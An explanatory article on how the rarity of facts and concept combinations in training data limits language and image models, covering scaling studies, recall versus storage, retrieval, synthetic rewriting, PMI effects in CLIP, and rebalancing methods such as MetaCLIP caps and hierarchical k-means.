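The ratio of the first two coefficients implies that a model needs about twice as many parameters to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works. Climate change has about 1.2 million works and the prevention of school dropout in rural areas has 32, so a model needs about 26 times as many parameters to score as well on the second topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on the first and 0.43 on the second. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second would take about 50 trillion parameters.

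That estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested. The number of works also measures how many correct answers exist, so a list of ten references is harder to fill when only 32 works match the topic. Smith and colleagues call their study correlational, and it covers only English.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. The gain was 30 points in the fourth tier and 2 in the seventh, which includes questions about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Some of this relation comes from the design, because Li assigned questions to tiers by how large a model had to be to answer them.

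Li's second finding depends less on the tiers. Small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones on reasoning tests, and earlier research estimated that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, models of a fixed size would gain about 15 points of accuracy a year on Li's questions. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain at a fixed size was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

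Li argues that better training can make a skill more compact, but a model has to store an arbitrary fact in full. If a founding year could fall anywhere in a 500-year range, recording it takes about nine bits, however good the training method is.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% on Li's questions and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74%, but the newer model declined to answer more often. Li counted refusals as failures, so a model that refuses more often can appear to have stored less.

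### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but the question didn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They treated a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They treated it as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the passage, two of them in reverse. (For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band first played there.)

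The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they didn't reason first. The table breaks down Gemini 3 Pro's results by the popularity of the Wikipedia page, with shares calculated from the published rates.

| Outcome | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Stored and recalled directly | 84.2% | 59.8% |
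| Added by reasoning before the answer | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| Stored but still not recalled | 4.1% | 15.7% |

Without reasoning, the gap between popular and rare facts is about 24 points, and failure to store the facts accounts for only about 5 of them. This is good evidence that recall is the main problem for Wikipedia facts in the largest models. Smaller models still fail to store many facts. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion.

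The test favours storage over recall, since one success with a long, helpful passage counts as storage, while recall requires success on all four questions. This strict standard probably inflates the number of recall failures, especially because models do worse on reverse questions.

Training data also covers Wikipedia's rare facts unusually well, since developers favour the site and many others copy it. In the table, storage failures are 11 times as common for rare pages as for popular ones, while direct recall failures are a little more than twice as common. Storage failures may therefore become the main problem for much rarer facts.

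Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested even rarer facts with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They searched the data for the names of entities and wrote multiple-choice questions about those that appeared exactly once. A linear probe on the model's internal states scored 84% on these facts, while the model's own answers scored 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because they seem to have different chance levels. The largest model's probe scored about 51% on events after the training data ended, which suggests that chance for the probe is about 50%, whereas guessing on a multiple-choice question usually scores less. An exact search also misses other spellings of a name, so some of these entities may have appeared more than once.

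### Why reasoning helps

Reasoning can help a language model answer a simple question about one fact, even though such a question has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone.

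The content of the reasoning explains most of the rest. The reasoning often lists facts related to the question, and when Gekhman and colleagues switched it off and gave the model only those facts, the model kept most of the gain. Recalling one fact seems to make a related one easier to recall. But the model can invent some of these facts, and when it did, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

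Reasoning does little to recover facts that a model never stored. In Li's test, it helped most in the middle tiers and not at all in the rarest one. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Models may still get better at recall, because *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use their best recall strategies by default and that reinforcement learning can teach them better ones.

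### Retrieval and rewriting

Retrieval avoids the problem by searching a collection for relevant text and adding it to the prompt. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions. For popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate because the retrieved paragraph was misleading. Using retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

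Retrieval also has a mild frequency bias. Kandpal and colleagues found that a standard keyword search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when a question had few relevant documents. Retrieval can help only if the collection being searched contains the fact.

Another remedy is to rewrite rare documents in many forms and train on the results. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose ways of studying each document, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and then to carry them out in writing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the output and tested it on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia.

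| Training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, but the document in the prompt | 65.9% |

Adding text about rare facts fixed many of the failures, which is part of the evidence that Kandpal and colleagues' deletion test could not provide. Varied text helped far more than repeated text.

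Lin and colleagues got this result under favourable conditions, training on exactly the documents that held the answers. Accuracy fell substantially when they added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, but a higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary pretraining data largely fixed this. They then rewrote 6 million Wikipedia articles into 1 trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions. A small model can evidently hold many more facts than ordinary web text teaches it, but this method requires first choosing which documents to rewrite so extensively.

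### Rebalanced web text

Rebalancing changes the mix of existing documents instead of writing new ones. Vo and colleagues applied the clustering method they had used on images to two pools of Common Crawl text: a rawer pool of 789 million documents, and a pool of 641 million that had already passed through a filter favouring text that resembles Wikipedia. From each pool they drew 200 million documents spread evenly over the clusters. They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models for 210 billion tokens each, one on each pool and one on each rebalanced set.

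| Training text | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawer pool | 35.5 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 41.3 |
| Rawer pool, rebalanced | 40.1 | 53.1 | 22.5 | 43.7 |
| Wikipedia-like pool | 37.6 | 51.4 | 27.5 | 53.1 |
| Wikipedia-like pool, rebalanced | 40.8 | 52.7 | 28.0 | 54.1 |

Rebalancing helped on every test, but the choice of pool mattered more for factual questions. Models trained on the Wikipedia-like pool scored 8.4 points higher on Natural Questions and 11.8 higher on TriviaQA than models trained on the rawer pool, while rebalancing the rawer pool added only 3.4 and 2.4 points. On school science questions, rebalancing helped more than the filter did.

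The experiment can't separate the effect of balancing the data from the effect of removing repeated or low-quality text. Near-copies of a page have similar embeddings and land in the same cluster, so sampling evenly across clusters discards most of them. The same happens to spam and boilerplate if they form large clusters. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consider the quality of individual documents. A clearer test would first remove duplicates and low-quality pages from the pool, then compare a balanced sample with a random one of the same size.

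The results also don't show that the models learned more rare facts. Mallen and colleagues note that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions, and most TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. Higher average scores on these datasets could come entirely from moderately common facts. Testing the same four models on PopQA, with results split by popularity, would show whether they learned more rare facts.

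### What rare items can borrow from frequent ones

Learning frequent facts does little to help a model learn a rare one. A model can learn from thousands of pages about other poets that poets have birthplaces, but not where a particular poet was born. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a model can often reach a lower loss by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the rare correct name. Better optimisers speed up the learning of rare items, but they don't give the model information that the text lacks.

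Unlike rare facts, grammar and reasoning patterns appear on almost every page. A sentence about an obscure village uses the same grammar as one about Paris. This fits the decades-to-years result, where the frequency of the number hardly mattered, and Li's finding that skills become more compact over time while facts don't. A language model can therefore write fluently about a subject and get its details wrong.

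Images fall between these cases. An image encoder can learn many of the features it needs for guenons from pictures of other animals. But those features don't determine the word "guenon", so learning the name is closer to learning a separate fact. This may be why CLIP's image features can distinguish aircraft that the model fails to name.

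## Familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations

Most photographs show several things at once, so a model can learn every concept in a picture without training on an image that shows them together. A set of n concepts forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 1,000 concepts, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

### Why most pairs never appear

Suppose each of the million images in the 1,000-concept example shows two concepts instead of one, drawn independently with α = 1. The concepts of rank i and rank j then appear together in about 35,700/(i × j) images on average. The top two share about 17,800 images, the first and last share about 36, and the last two share 0.04, or one in every 28 million images. The rarest concept still appears in about 267 images, but about 70% of the pairs appear in none. The dataset would need about 7.5 billion images for the rarest pair to appear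 in 267 of them.

Concepts don't appear together independently in real images, because things found in different places are seldom in the same picture. *DOS* (2025) found that objects with dissimilar typical backgrounds appear together significantly less often in LAION-400M captions. Over 63% of those captions have fewer than three noun phrases, so most don't describe several objects. Combinations become even rarer when an attribute is added. In 10 million DataComp captions, *SuperCLIP* (2025) counted 367 that mention both an animal and a tree, and only 2 that also mention playing.

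### What recombination would save

A model that embeds a picture by adding up one vector per concept doesn't need to see every combination of concepts. Its embedding of a blue cube equals that of a red cube, plus that of a blue sphere, minus that of a red sphere. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if the concept vectors are also linearly independent, a linear classifier can recognise every combination after training on each value, such as blue or cube, in only two of them. For 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, that means training on 2,000 combinations out of a million.

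They also trained ResNet-50 networks on simple images that vary in two labelled respects, such as colour and shape, and left some combinations out of training. When each respect had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones, even after they quadrupled the number of images. When training covered more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

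Large pretrained encoders have learned some of this additive structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) found that sums of concept vectors explain 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP (a CLIP variant) and DINO models, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders with higher percentages also did better on unseen combinations.

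Some concepts are easier to recombine than others. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, but "before a game" looks very different from "before an exam".

### Known objects in unseen combinations

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on photographs whose combination of objects was missing from its pretraining data. They used Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, the two retrieval tests from the study by Udandarao and colleagues, in which a model matches photographs with captions. They also counted 945 nouns from the captions by the same method as that study.

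A test sample counted as an unfamiliar combination if each of its objects occurred somewhere in the pretraining data but no single pretraining pair contained them all. Depending on the pretraining set, this was true of 17% to 44% of samples when the task was finding images and 89% to 98% when it was finding captions. The share is higher for finding captions because photographs contain many background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

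Wiedemer and colleagues predicted success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. If one object appears in 100 pairs and the other in 1,000,000, the mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects that appear in 10,000 pairs each. Using the geometric mean assumes that the model handles each object separately, like a search engine that finds pictures of the first object and then filters them for the second. The chance of success is then the product of the chances for each object.

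They fitted a logistic regression to predict from this mean whether the right item is among the top ten results. Across 11 CLIP models, success rose steadily with the mean frequency and levelled off only where models were close to perfect. Every fit was significant at p < 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the p-values don't measure how closely success follows frequency for individual samples. Models found images about as well for unseen combinations as for seen ones, but were slightly worse at finding captions for unseen combinations.

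These combinations are less new than the term "unfamiliar" implies, though. A photograph of six objects counts as an unfamiliar combination if no image-caption pair in the pretraining data contains all six, even if every two of them often appear together. The count also misses images that show all the objects together if the caption leaves one out.

Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately, and that balancing their frequencies should improve its handling of new combinations. A controlled test with an image generator supports this. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) chose two pairs of concepts that never occurred together in its data. It took a model that had seen none of these concepts, continued training it on separate images of each, and then tested it with 25 prompts per pair that asked for both concepts in one image.

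| Pair | Images of the commoner concept | Images of the rarer concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Training on five times as much data in the same proportions made little difference, while discarding most images of the more common concept roughly tripled the success rate. Each figure is based on only 25 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

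### Pointwise mutual information

Rare pairs usually consist of rare concepts, so a plain count of pairs can't show whether the combination itself causes trouble. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

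PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Suppose that in a million captions "dog" occurs 10,000 times and "frisbee" and "submarine" 1,000 times each. By chance, "dog" would share about 10 captions with each of the other two. If it shares 200 with "frisbee", the PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0. If it shares one with "submarine", the PMI is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The two pairs differ in PMI even though "frisbee" and "submarine" are equally common.

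Qu and Xie computed PMI for the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M captions, which form about 236 million pairs. They added a small constant to the counts so that pairs with no shared caption also get a value. Their published values are far lower than those above because their formula divides by the numbers of possible words and pairs instead of the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Without the shift, "rifle" and "muffin" would have a PMI of roughly −3.9, which means they appear together about one-fiftieth as often as expected by chance. "Breakfast" and "banana" would have a PMI of roughly 1.2, or about three times as often as expected by chance.

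### Unusual companions

Qu and Xie then chose 200,000 pairs that each combine an ImageNet category with another word for a visible thing. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the images into ImageNet categories. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's PMI, and was 14 points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. They describe this as a relative difference of 30%, which implies accuracies of roughly 47% and 33%. Using the average PMI of all word pairs in the caption gave a correlation of 0.99 and a gap of 18 points.

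As with single concepts, a correlation this high must describe averages over groups. If PMI is roughly normally distributed, a 14-point gap between the extremes gives a correlation of only about 0.07 across individual images, so unusual combinations explain very little about which images CLIP gets wrong.

Image generators may also draw unusual pairs badly. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) found that they score consistently lower on 113 rare pairs than on matched common ones. Qu and Xie's second test avoids most of this problem by pasting a small cut-out of another object, at most a tenth of the picture's size, onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation with PMI was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Poor drawing can't explain much of this gap because the main object stays the same. However, part of the gap may come from CLIP being helped by objects that usually appear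 with the main one, as well as from it being confused by objects that rarely do.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning on pasted images cut the gap on new pasted images from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the gap on generated images. In *Worse Together*, a later version of the paper, Qu and Xie still call fine-tuning on a broad range of PMI values promising.

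They also tested the chat model LLaVA-1.5 on questions about pictures. For each question, they averaged PMI over all word pairs in the question and its correct answer.

| Test | Image encoder | Correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 0.70 | 15 points |
| TextVQA | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.76 | 10 points |
| VQAv2, open-ended questions | CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 0.62 | 15 points |
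| VQAv2, open-ended questions | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.73 | 13 points |

Qu and Xie think the similar results for OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is secret, suggest that web datasets share the same long tail of pairs. But the similarity could also come from the language model, which is the same in both versions of LLaVA. When question and answer words often occur together, as "banana" and "yellow" presumably do, a language model can guess the answer without a good view of the image. A much larger CLIP encoder narrowed the gaps by less than 2 points, which fits this explanation. When the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA was also more likely to give it if the words in the question had a high PMI.

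### Whether the two findings conflict

Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP works on new combinations of familiar concepts. Qu and Xie, who measured something different, found that it is less accurate on unusual combinations.

| | Wiedemer and colleagues | Qu and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a photograph with its caption | Name one object while another is in view |
| Success | Right item among the top ten | Right class in first place |
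| What varies | Frequency of the single objects | How often two words meet, relative to chance |
| What stays fixed | The full combination never occurs in pretraining | The effect of single-word frequency, which PMI removes |
| Images | Real photographs | Generated or edited images |

Every object that a caption mentions helps to identify the photograph in retrieval, but a second object can cause errors in classification. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of the two objects' embeddings. This sum works well for finding a picture with a dog and a frisbee, but in classification the frisbee's embedding can move the sum towards a wrong class. CLIP also often fails to match attributes with objects, such as whether the cube or the sphere is red, so its success with lists of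 objects doesn't extend to every kind of combination. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only objects and expect attributes in scenes with several objects to be harder to predict.

A pair of words can also be missing from the training data without being unusual. Two words that each appear in 10,000 LAION-400M captions would share only 0.25 captions by chance, so finding no shared captions doesn't suggest that the words are unrelated. Two words with a million captions each would share 2,500 by chance. If they shared only 50, their PMI would be about −3.9, even though the model had seen 50 examples. Many of the unseen combinations in real photographs probably involve words too rare to be expected together in a caption, while Qu and Xie's lowest 5% consists of pairs that occur far less often than chance.

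The results are therefore compatible. CLIP can recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but less reliably when the combination is unusual. Neither paper tests this directly by using both single-object frequency and PMI to predict success on the same photographs.

The training loss may cause the penalty for unfamiliar combinations. According to *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), frequent pairings of an object and a scene contribute most to the part of CLIP's gradient that raises the similarity between the scene in an image and the object's name in a caption. An image of a kitchen then becomes more similar to the word "stove" even when no stove is visible, while an image of a stove on a beach doesn't get this increase from its scene.

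### Tests on ordinary photographs

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the same penalty in unedited photographs. They computed a version of PMI that runs from −1 to 1 for the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of labelled everyday scenes. For each category, they compared photographs showing it with typical companions to photographs showing it with atypical ones, leaving out those with both. All five families of models did worse with atypical companions, by 5.4 points for the best object detector and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The gap was smaller for larger models but didn't shrink with more pretraining data.

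This makes it unlikely that the effect comes only from generated or edited images. But atypical scenes may be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects, and the COCO statistics only approximate those of each model's pretraining data. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 scenes, including pairs that never occur together in COCO's training images, and found gaps there too. In blinded studies, human viewers confirmed that faulty rendering didn't cause the gaps.

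Gairola and colleagues also tried pasting objects into training images where they would rarely appear. This reduced the gap by up to 23.0 points on their generated scenes but by at most 1.6 points on COCO photographs. Qu and Xie's fine-tuning similarly failed to carry over, so models may be learning to handle one kind of artificial image more than unusual combinations in general.

The link between pair frequency and accuracy may also depend on the task. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) tested models on SCAN, an artificial language of simple commands, and found that the frequencies of concepts and of their pairs were at most weakly associated with correct answers. A measure based on the geometry of each model's features predicted the failures better.

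## How pretraining data is rebalanced without labels

Rebalancing a dataset requires identifying which samples share a concept, but the billions of images in a web crawl are unlabelled. If the images have captions, a program can search the captions for words that name concepts. Otherwise, it can compute an embedding for each image and group images whose embeddings are close together.

### A cap on every search query

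Radford and colleagues used words when they capped CLIP's data at 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search queries. They published few other details, so Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed the procedure and applied it to pairs from Common Crawl. They call the result MetaCLIP, because they refer to the list of queries as metadata. The list follows CLIP's description:

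| Source of queries | Number |
|---|---|
| Words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia | 251,465 |
| Two-word phrases from Wikipedia with high pointwise mutual information | 100,646 |
| Entries in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning | 86,654 |
| Titles of frequently viewed Wikipedia articles | 61,235 |

A program searched every caption for every query and dropped captions that contained none, which removed about half of the English pairs. The remaining 1.6 billion pairs had 5.6 billion matches, or 3.5 per caption. About 16,000 queries had more than 20,000 matches each and together accounted for about 95% of all matches, while 114,000 queries had none. The most frequent query was "of", with 120 million matches, and "photo" had 54 million.

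MetaCLIP then applies the cap by random sampling. If a query has n matches and the cap is t, it selects each match with probability t/n, or with certainty if n is below t. It keeps a pair if the pair is selected for at least one of its queries. A caption whose only match is "photo" has about a 0.04% chance of being kept, while one that also contains a query with fewer than 20,000 matches is always kept. This sampling reduced the 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million.

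Xu and colleagues trained the same type of model on several versions of the data, showing it 12.8 billion pairs in each run. The data for the last two columns came from a larger pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs.

| Zero-shot test | No cap, 1.6 billion pairs | Cap of 20,000, 400 million pairs | Cap of 20,000, 1 billion pairs | Cap of 170,000, 2.5 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
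| Birds | 50.8% | 63.4% | 71.4% | 67.8% |
| Flowers | 64.5% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Aircraft | 19.9% | 26.8% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Cars | 77.0% | 70.7% | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of 26 tests | 56.6% | 58.2% | 60.3% | 59.8% |

The capped model, trained on a quarter of the data, scored 12.6 points higher on birds. It did worse on cars, probably because the web is full of car advertisements and the cap discards most of them. Raising the cap to 170,000 restored accuracy on cars but lowered it on birds, flowers and aircraft. The average over all tests hardly changed, so the cap mostly determines which subjects benefit.

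Some of the gain may come from removing useless captions rather than from balance. Xu and colleagues point out that common queries also match captions such as "untitled photo", and the cap removes most of those.

### Why a tail remains after capping

Capping the number of matches per query shrinks the head of the distribution but adds no images to the tail. In the pool that Xu and colleagues used, 16,000 queries reach the cap of 20,000 matches and contribute 320 million in total, while the other 484,000 contribute roughly 300 million. If every query reached the cap, the dataset would contain 10 billion matches. The average is about 1,200 matches per query overall and about 600 for queries below the cap, so a capped query still has some 30 times as many matches as the average uncapped one.

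Common queries also exceed their cap, because a caption kept for one rare word brings all its common words with it. If the 400 million remaining captions average 3.5 matches each, like the captions in the pool, they contain 1.4 billion matches. A strict cap would allow about 620 million. The excess must all belong to common queries, since the program already keeps every match of the rare ones. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 of the remaining texts contain "photo", but under their own rule many more must remain because they match other queries.

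*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes metadata capping as a single step of a repeated balancing procedure, assuming for simplicity that each text has one keyword. Under that assumption, a single step can set every keyword's share exactly. When texts have several keywords, changing the share of "dog" also changes the share of every word that appears in captions with it.

The cap applies separately to each name, so a concept with several names, such as "ATM" and "cash machine", can get several caps. Caption writers also leave out some of what an image shows (reporting bias), and the program can't thin out content that captions don't mention, such as the sofas in the background of many dog photos.

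### Caps for each language

MetaCLIP used only English captions. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to other languages, and only about 44% of its captions are in English. It builds a separate query list for each language from WordNet entries in 31 languages and Wikipedia text in 329. A program identifies each caption's language and searches the caption only for queries in that language, because the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "mit" can refer to the university in English but means "with" in German.

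A single cap doesn't suit all languages. If a language's most common query has 150,000 matches, a cap of 170,000 leaves that language entirely unbalanced. Chuang and colleagues instead use the same share of matches from queries below the cap in every language. In English, a cap of 170,000 puts this share at 6%, the same as in the 400-million set. For every other language, they sort the queries by frequency and set the cap where the rarest queries add up to 6% of the matches.

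They compared the options on a small model. Babel-ImageNet is ImageNet with the class names translated into 280 languages.

| Query lists and caps | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 67.5% | – |
| All languages in one list | 62.1% | 31.2% |
| One list per language, same cap for all | 61.1% | 31.5% |
| One list and one cap per language | 64.7% | 31.5% |

Separate caps added 3.6 points in English and nothing on the translated test, probably because the single cap let common captions in other languages take up space that English captions could have used. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that separate caps help rare concepts in small languages.

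Adding the other languages helped with subjects that English captions neglect. With a large image encoder and the same number of training pairs, switching from English to worldwide data raised zero-shot accuracy on a landmark test from 52.8% to 65.8%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.5% because the model saw fewer English pairs. Training on 2.3 times as many pairs, which kept the number of English pairs the same as in the English-only run, raised ImageNet accuracy to 81.3% and landmark accuracy to 69.0%. A smaller encoder still lost ImageNet accuracy with this longer training, so model capacity matters as well as data balance.

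### Why plain k-means keeps the imbalance

Images without captions can be rebalanced by clustering their embeddings and taking the same number of images from each cluster. With plain k-means, this hardly rebalances the data, because concepts with many images get most of the clusters.

In the earlier example from Vo and colleagues, 5,000 points are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, with two more at 2 and two at 3. Splitting the dense group gives k-means a lower total squared distance than giving each group its own centre. With centres at 1, 2 and 3, the total is 5,000 × 0.2²/12, or about 16.7. With centres at 0.95, 1.05 and 2.5, the dense group contributes 5,000 × 0.1²/12, or about 4.2, and the four outliers contribute 4 × 0.5² = 1, for a total of about 5.2. The paper gives 6.0, which doesn't change the conclusion.

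Splitting the dense group reduces the k-means error, the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centers, by 12.5. Merging two rare groups of n points each that are 1 apart increases it by n/2. K-means would therefore keep the rare groups separate only if each had more than 25 points, even if a person could easily tell them apart.

The same trade-off holds in more dimensions. Let p be the density of the data at some place, n the density of the centres there, and d the number of dimensions. The more centres a region has, the closer each point is to one, and the typical squared distance is proportional to n^(−2/d). K-means then approximately minimises

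∫ p · n^(−2/d) dx

for a fixed number of centres. Setting the derivative to zero gives Zador's result, which the earlier section on counting concepts used:

n ∝ p^(d/(d+2)).

The average number of images per cluster is proportional to p/n, or p^(2/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data, n is the density of cluster centers and d is the number of dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, clusters in a region 1,000 times as dense as another contain only 1.4% more images on average, so taking ten images from every cluster is almost the same as drawing images at random.

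Vo and colleagues considered replacing the squared distance in k-means with the distance raised to a higher power s, which reduces the influence of the many points close to a centre. The exponent in the derivation above then becomes d/(d+s), so in 1,024 dimensions s would have to be 1,024 to bring the exponent down to a half. Finding the centres also takes much more computation, because the best centre for a cluster is no longer the average of its points.

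### Clustering the centres again

Their solution is to run ordinary k-means on the centres that an earlier run produced. The centres are slightly more evenly spread than the data, and the centres of the centres more evenly still. For their 743 million web images, the procedure went as follows:

1. K-means grouped the images into 10 million clusters of about 74 images each.
2. K-means grouped those 10 million centres into 500,000 clusters, then the 500,000 centres into 50,000 clusters, and finally those into 10,000.
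3. At each of the upper three levels, the program repeated the clustering ten times. Each time it took the members nearest to the centre of every cluster, up to half the average cluster size, ran k-means on this selection alone, and assigned all members of that level to the new centres.

The third step, called resampling, is needed because each level leaves far fewer points than the one before, so the data would soon run out. Selecting the same number of members from each cluster gives a set that is spread like the centres, so each repetition flattens the distribution again without losing points.

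Vo and colleagues chose the starting centres with k-means++, which tends to place them far from one another. Much of the benefit of curation disappeared when they switched to random starting centres, which mostly land in dense regions.

Sampling then runs from the top of the hierarchy down. The program sets one quota for all top-level clusters, and a cluster with fewer images than the quota contributes all of them. It chooses the quota that brings the total closest to the target size. If three clusters have 1,000, 100 and 10 images and the target is 210, the quota is 100. Each cluster's share is then divided among its sub-clusters by the same rule, down to the lowest level, where the program draws images at random. This balances kinds of dog within "dog" as well as dogs against motorbikes, and it worked better than drawing directly from the top-level clusters.

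The target was 100 million images. The nine large clusters of bedrooms, interiors and buildings held about 5% of the pool but supplied about 600,000 images, or 0.6% of the curated set. If all nine filled their quota, the quota was about 67,000 images per cluster. At most about 1,500 of the 10,000 clusters can have supplied that many, because together they would already reach the target. Most clusters must have run out of images before filling the quota, so this method also leaves a tail, for the same reason a cap does.

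### Whether the theory reaches real embeddings

After T runs of k-means, the exponent is (d/(d+2))^T. Vo and colleagues count 31 runs for their four-level version. The embeddings have 1,024 components, but their effective number of dimensions may be far smaller, and the table shows how much that matters. The last column gives the remaining density ratio between two regions when one was originally 1,000 times as dense as the other.

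| Effective dimensions | Exponent after 1 run | Exponent after 4 runs | Exponent after 31 runs | Ratio left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.94 | about 670 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 | about 42 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.05 | about 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | almost 0 | 1 |

With 20 effective dimensions, 31 runs would flatten the distribution almost completely, but with 1,024 they would change very little. Vo and colleagues prove that each run brings the distribution closer to uniform, and that it becomes uniform after infinitely many runs, but they don't estimate the effective dimension, which determines how many runs are enough. Their simulation uses points in a plane, the easiest case in the table.

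The bedroom figures suggest that the real data behave much more like the lower rows. If the data had 1,024 effective dimensions, the share of bedroom images should have stayed near 5%, but it fell to about an eighth of that. The formula may not apply exactly, because it assumes many points per centre and the top level averages only five per cluster.

The embedding also affects the result. When Vo and colleagues replaced their ImageNet-pretrained network with one pretrained on the raw pool, the resulting dataset gave worse features than uncurated data on six of seven tests. A network that has learned little about rare concepts probably can't place them in separate clusters, so the method needs a fairly unbiased encoder to begin with.

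### Retrieval from chosen datasets

DINOv2 starts from a seed set of existing datasets and adds similar images from the web, without using labels. It computes embeddings for the seed images and for a large pool of web images, then collects the web images closest to the seeds. The balance comes from the seed set. If ImageNet contributes about 1,300 pictures of guenons and 1,300 of baseball, the method retrieves about the same number of web images for each, however common each subject is on the web.

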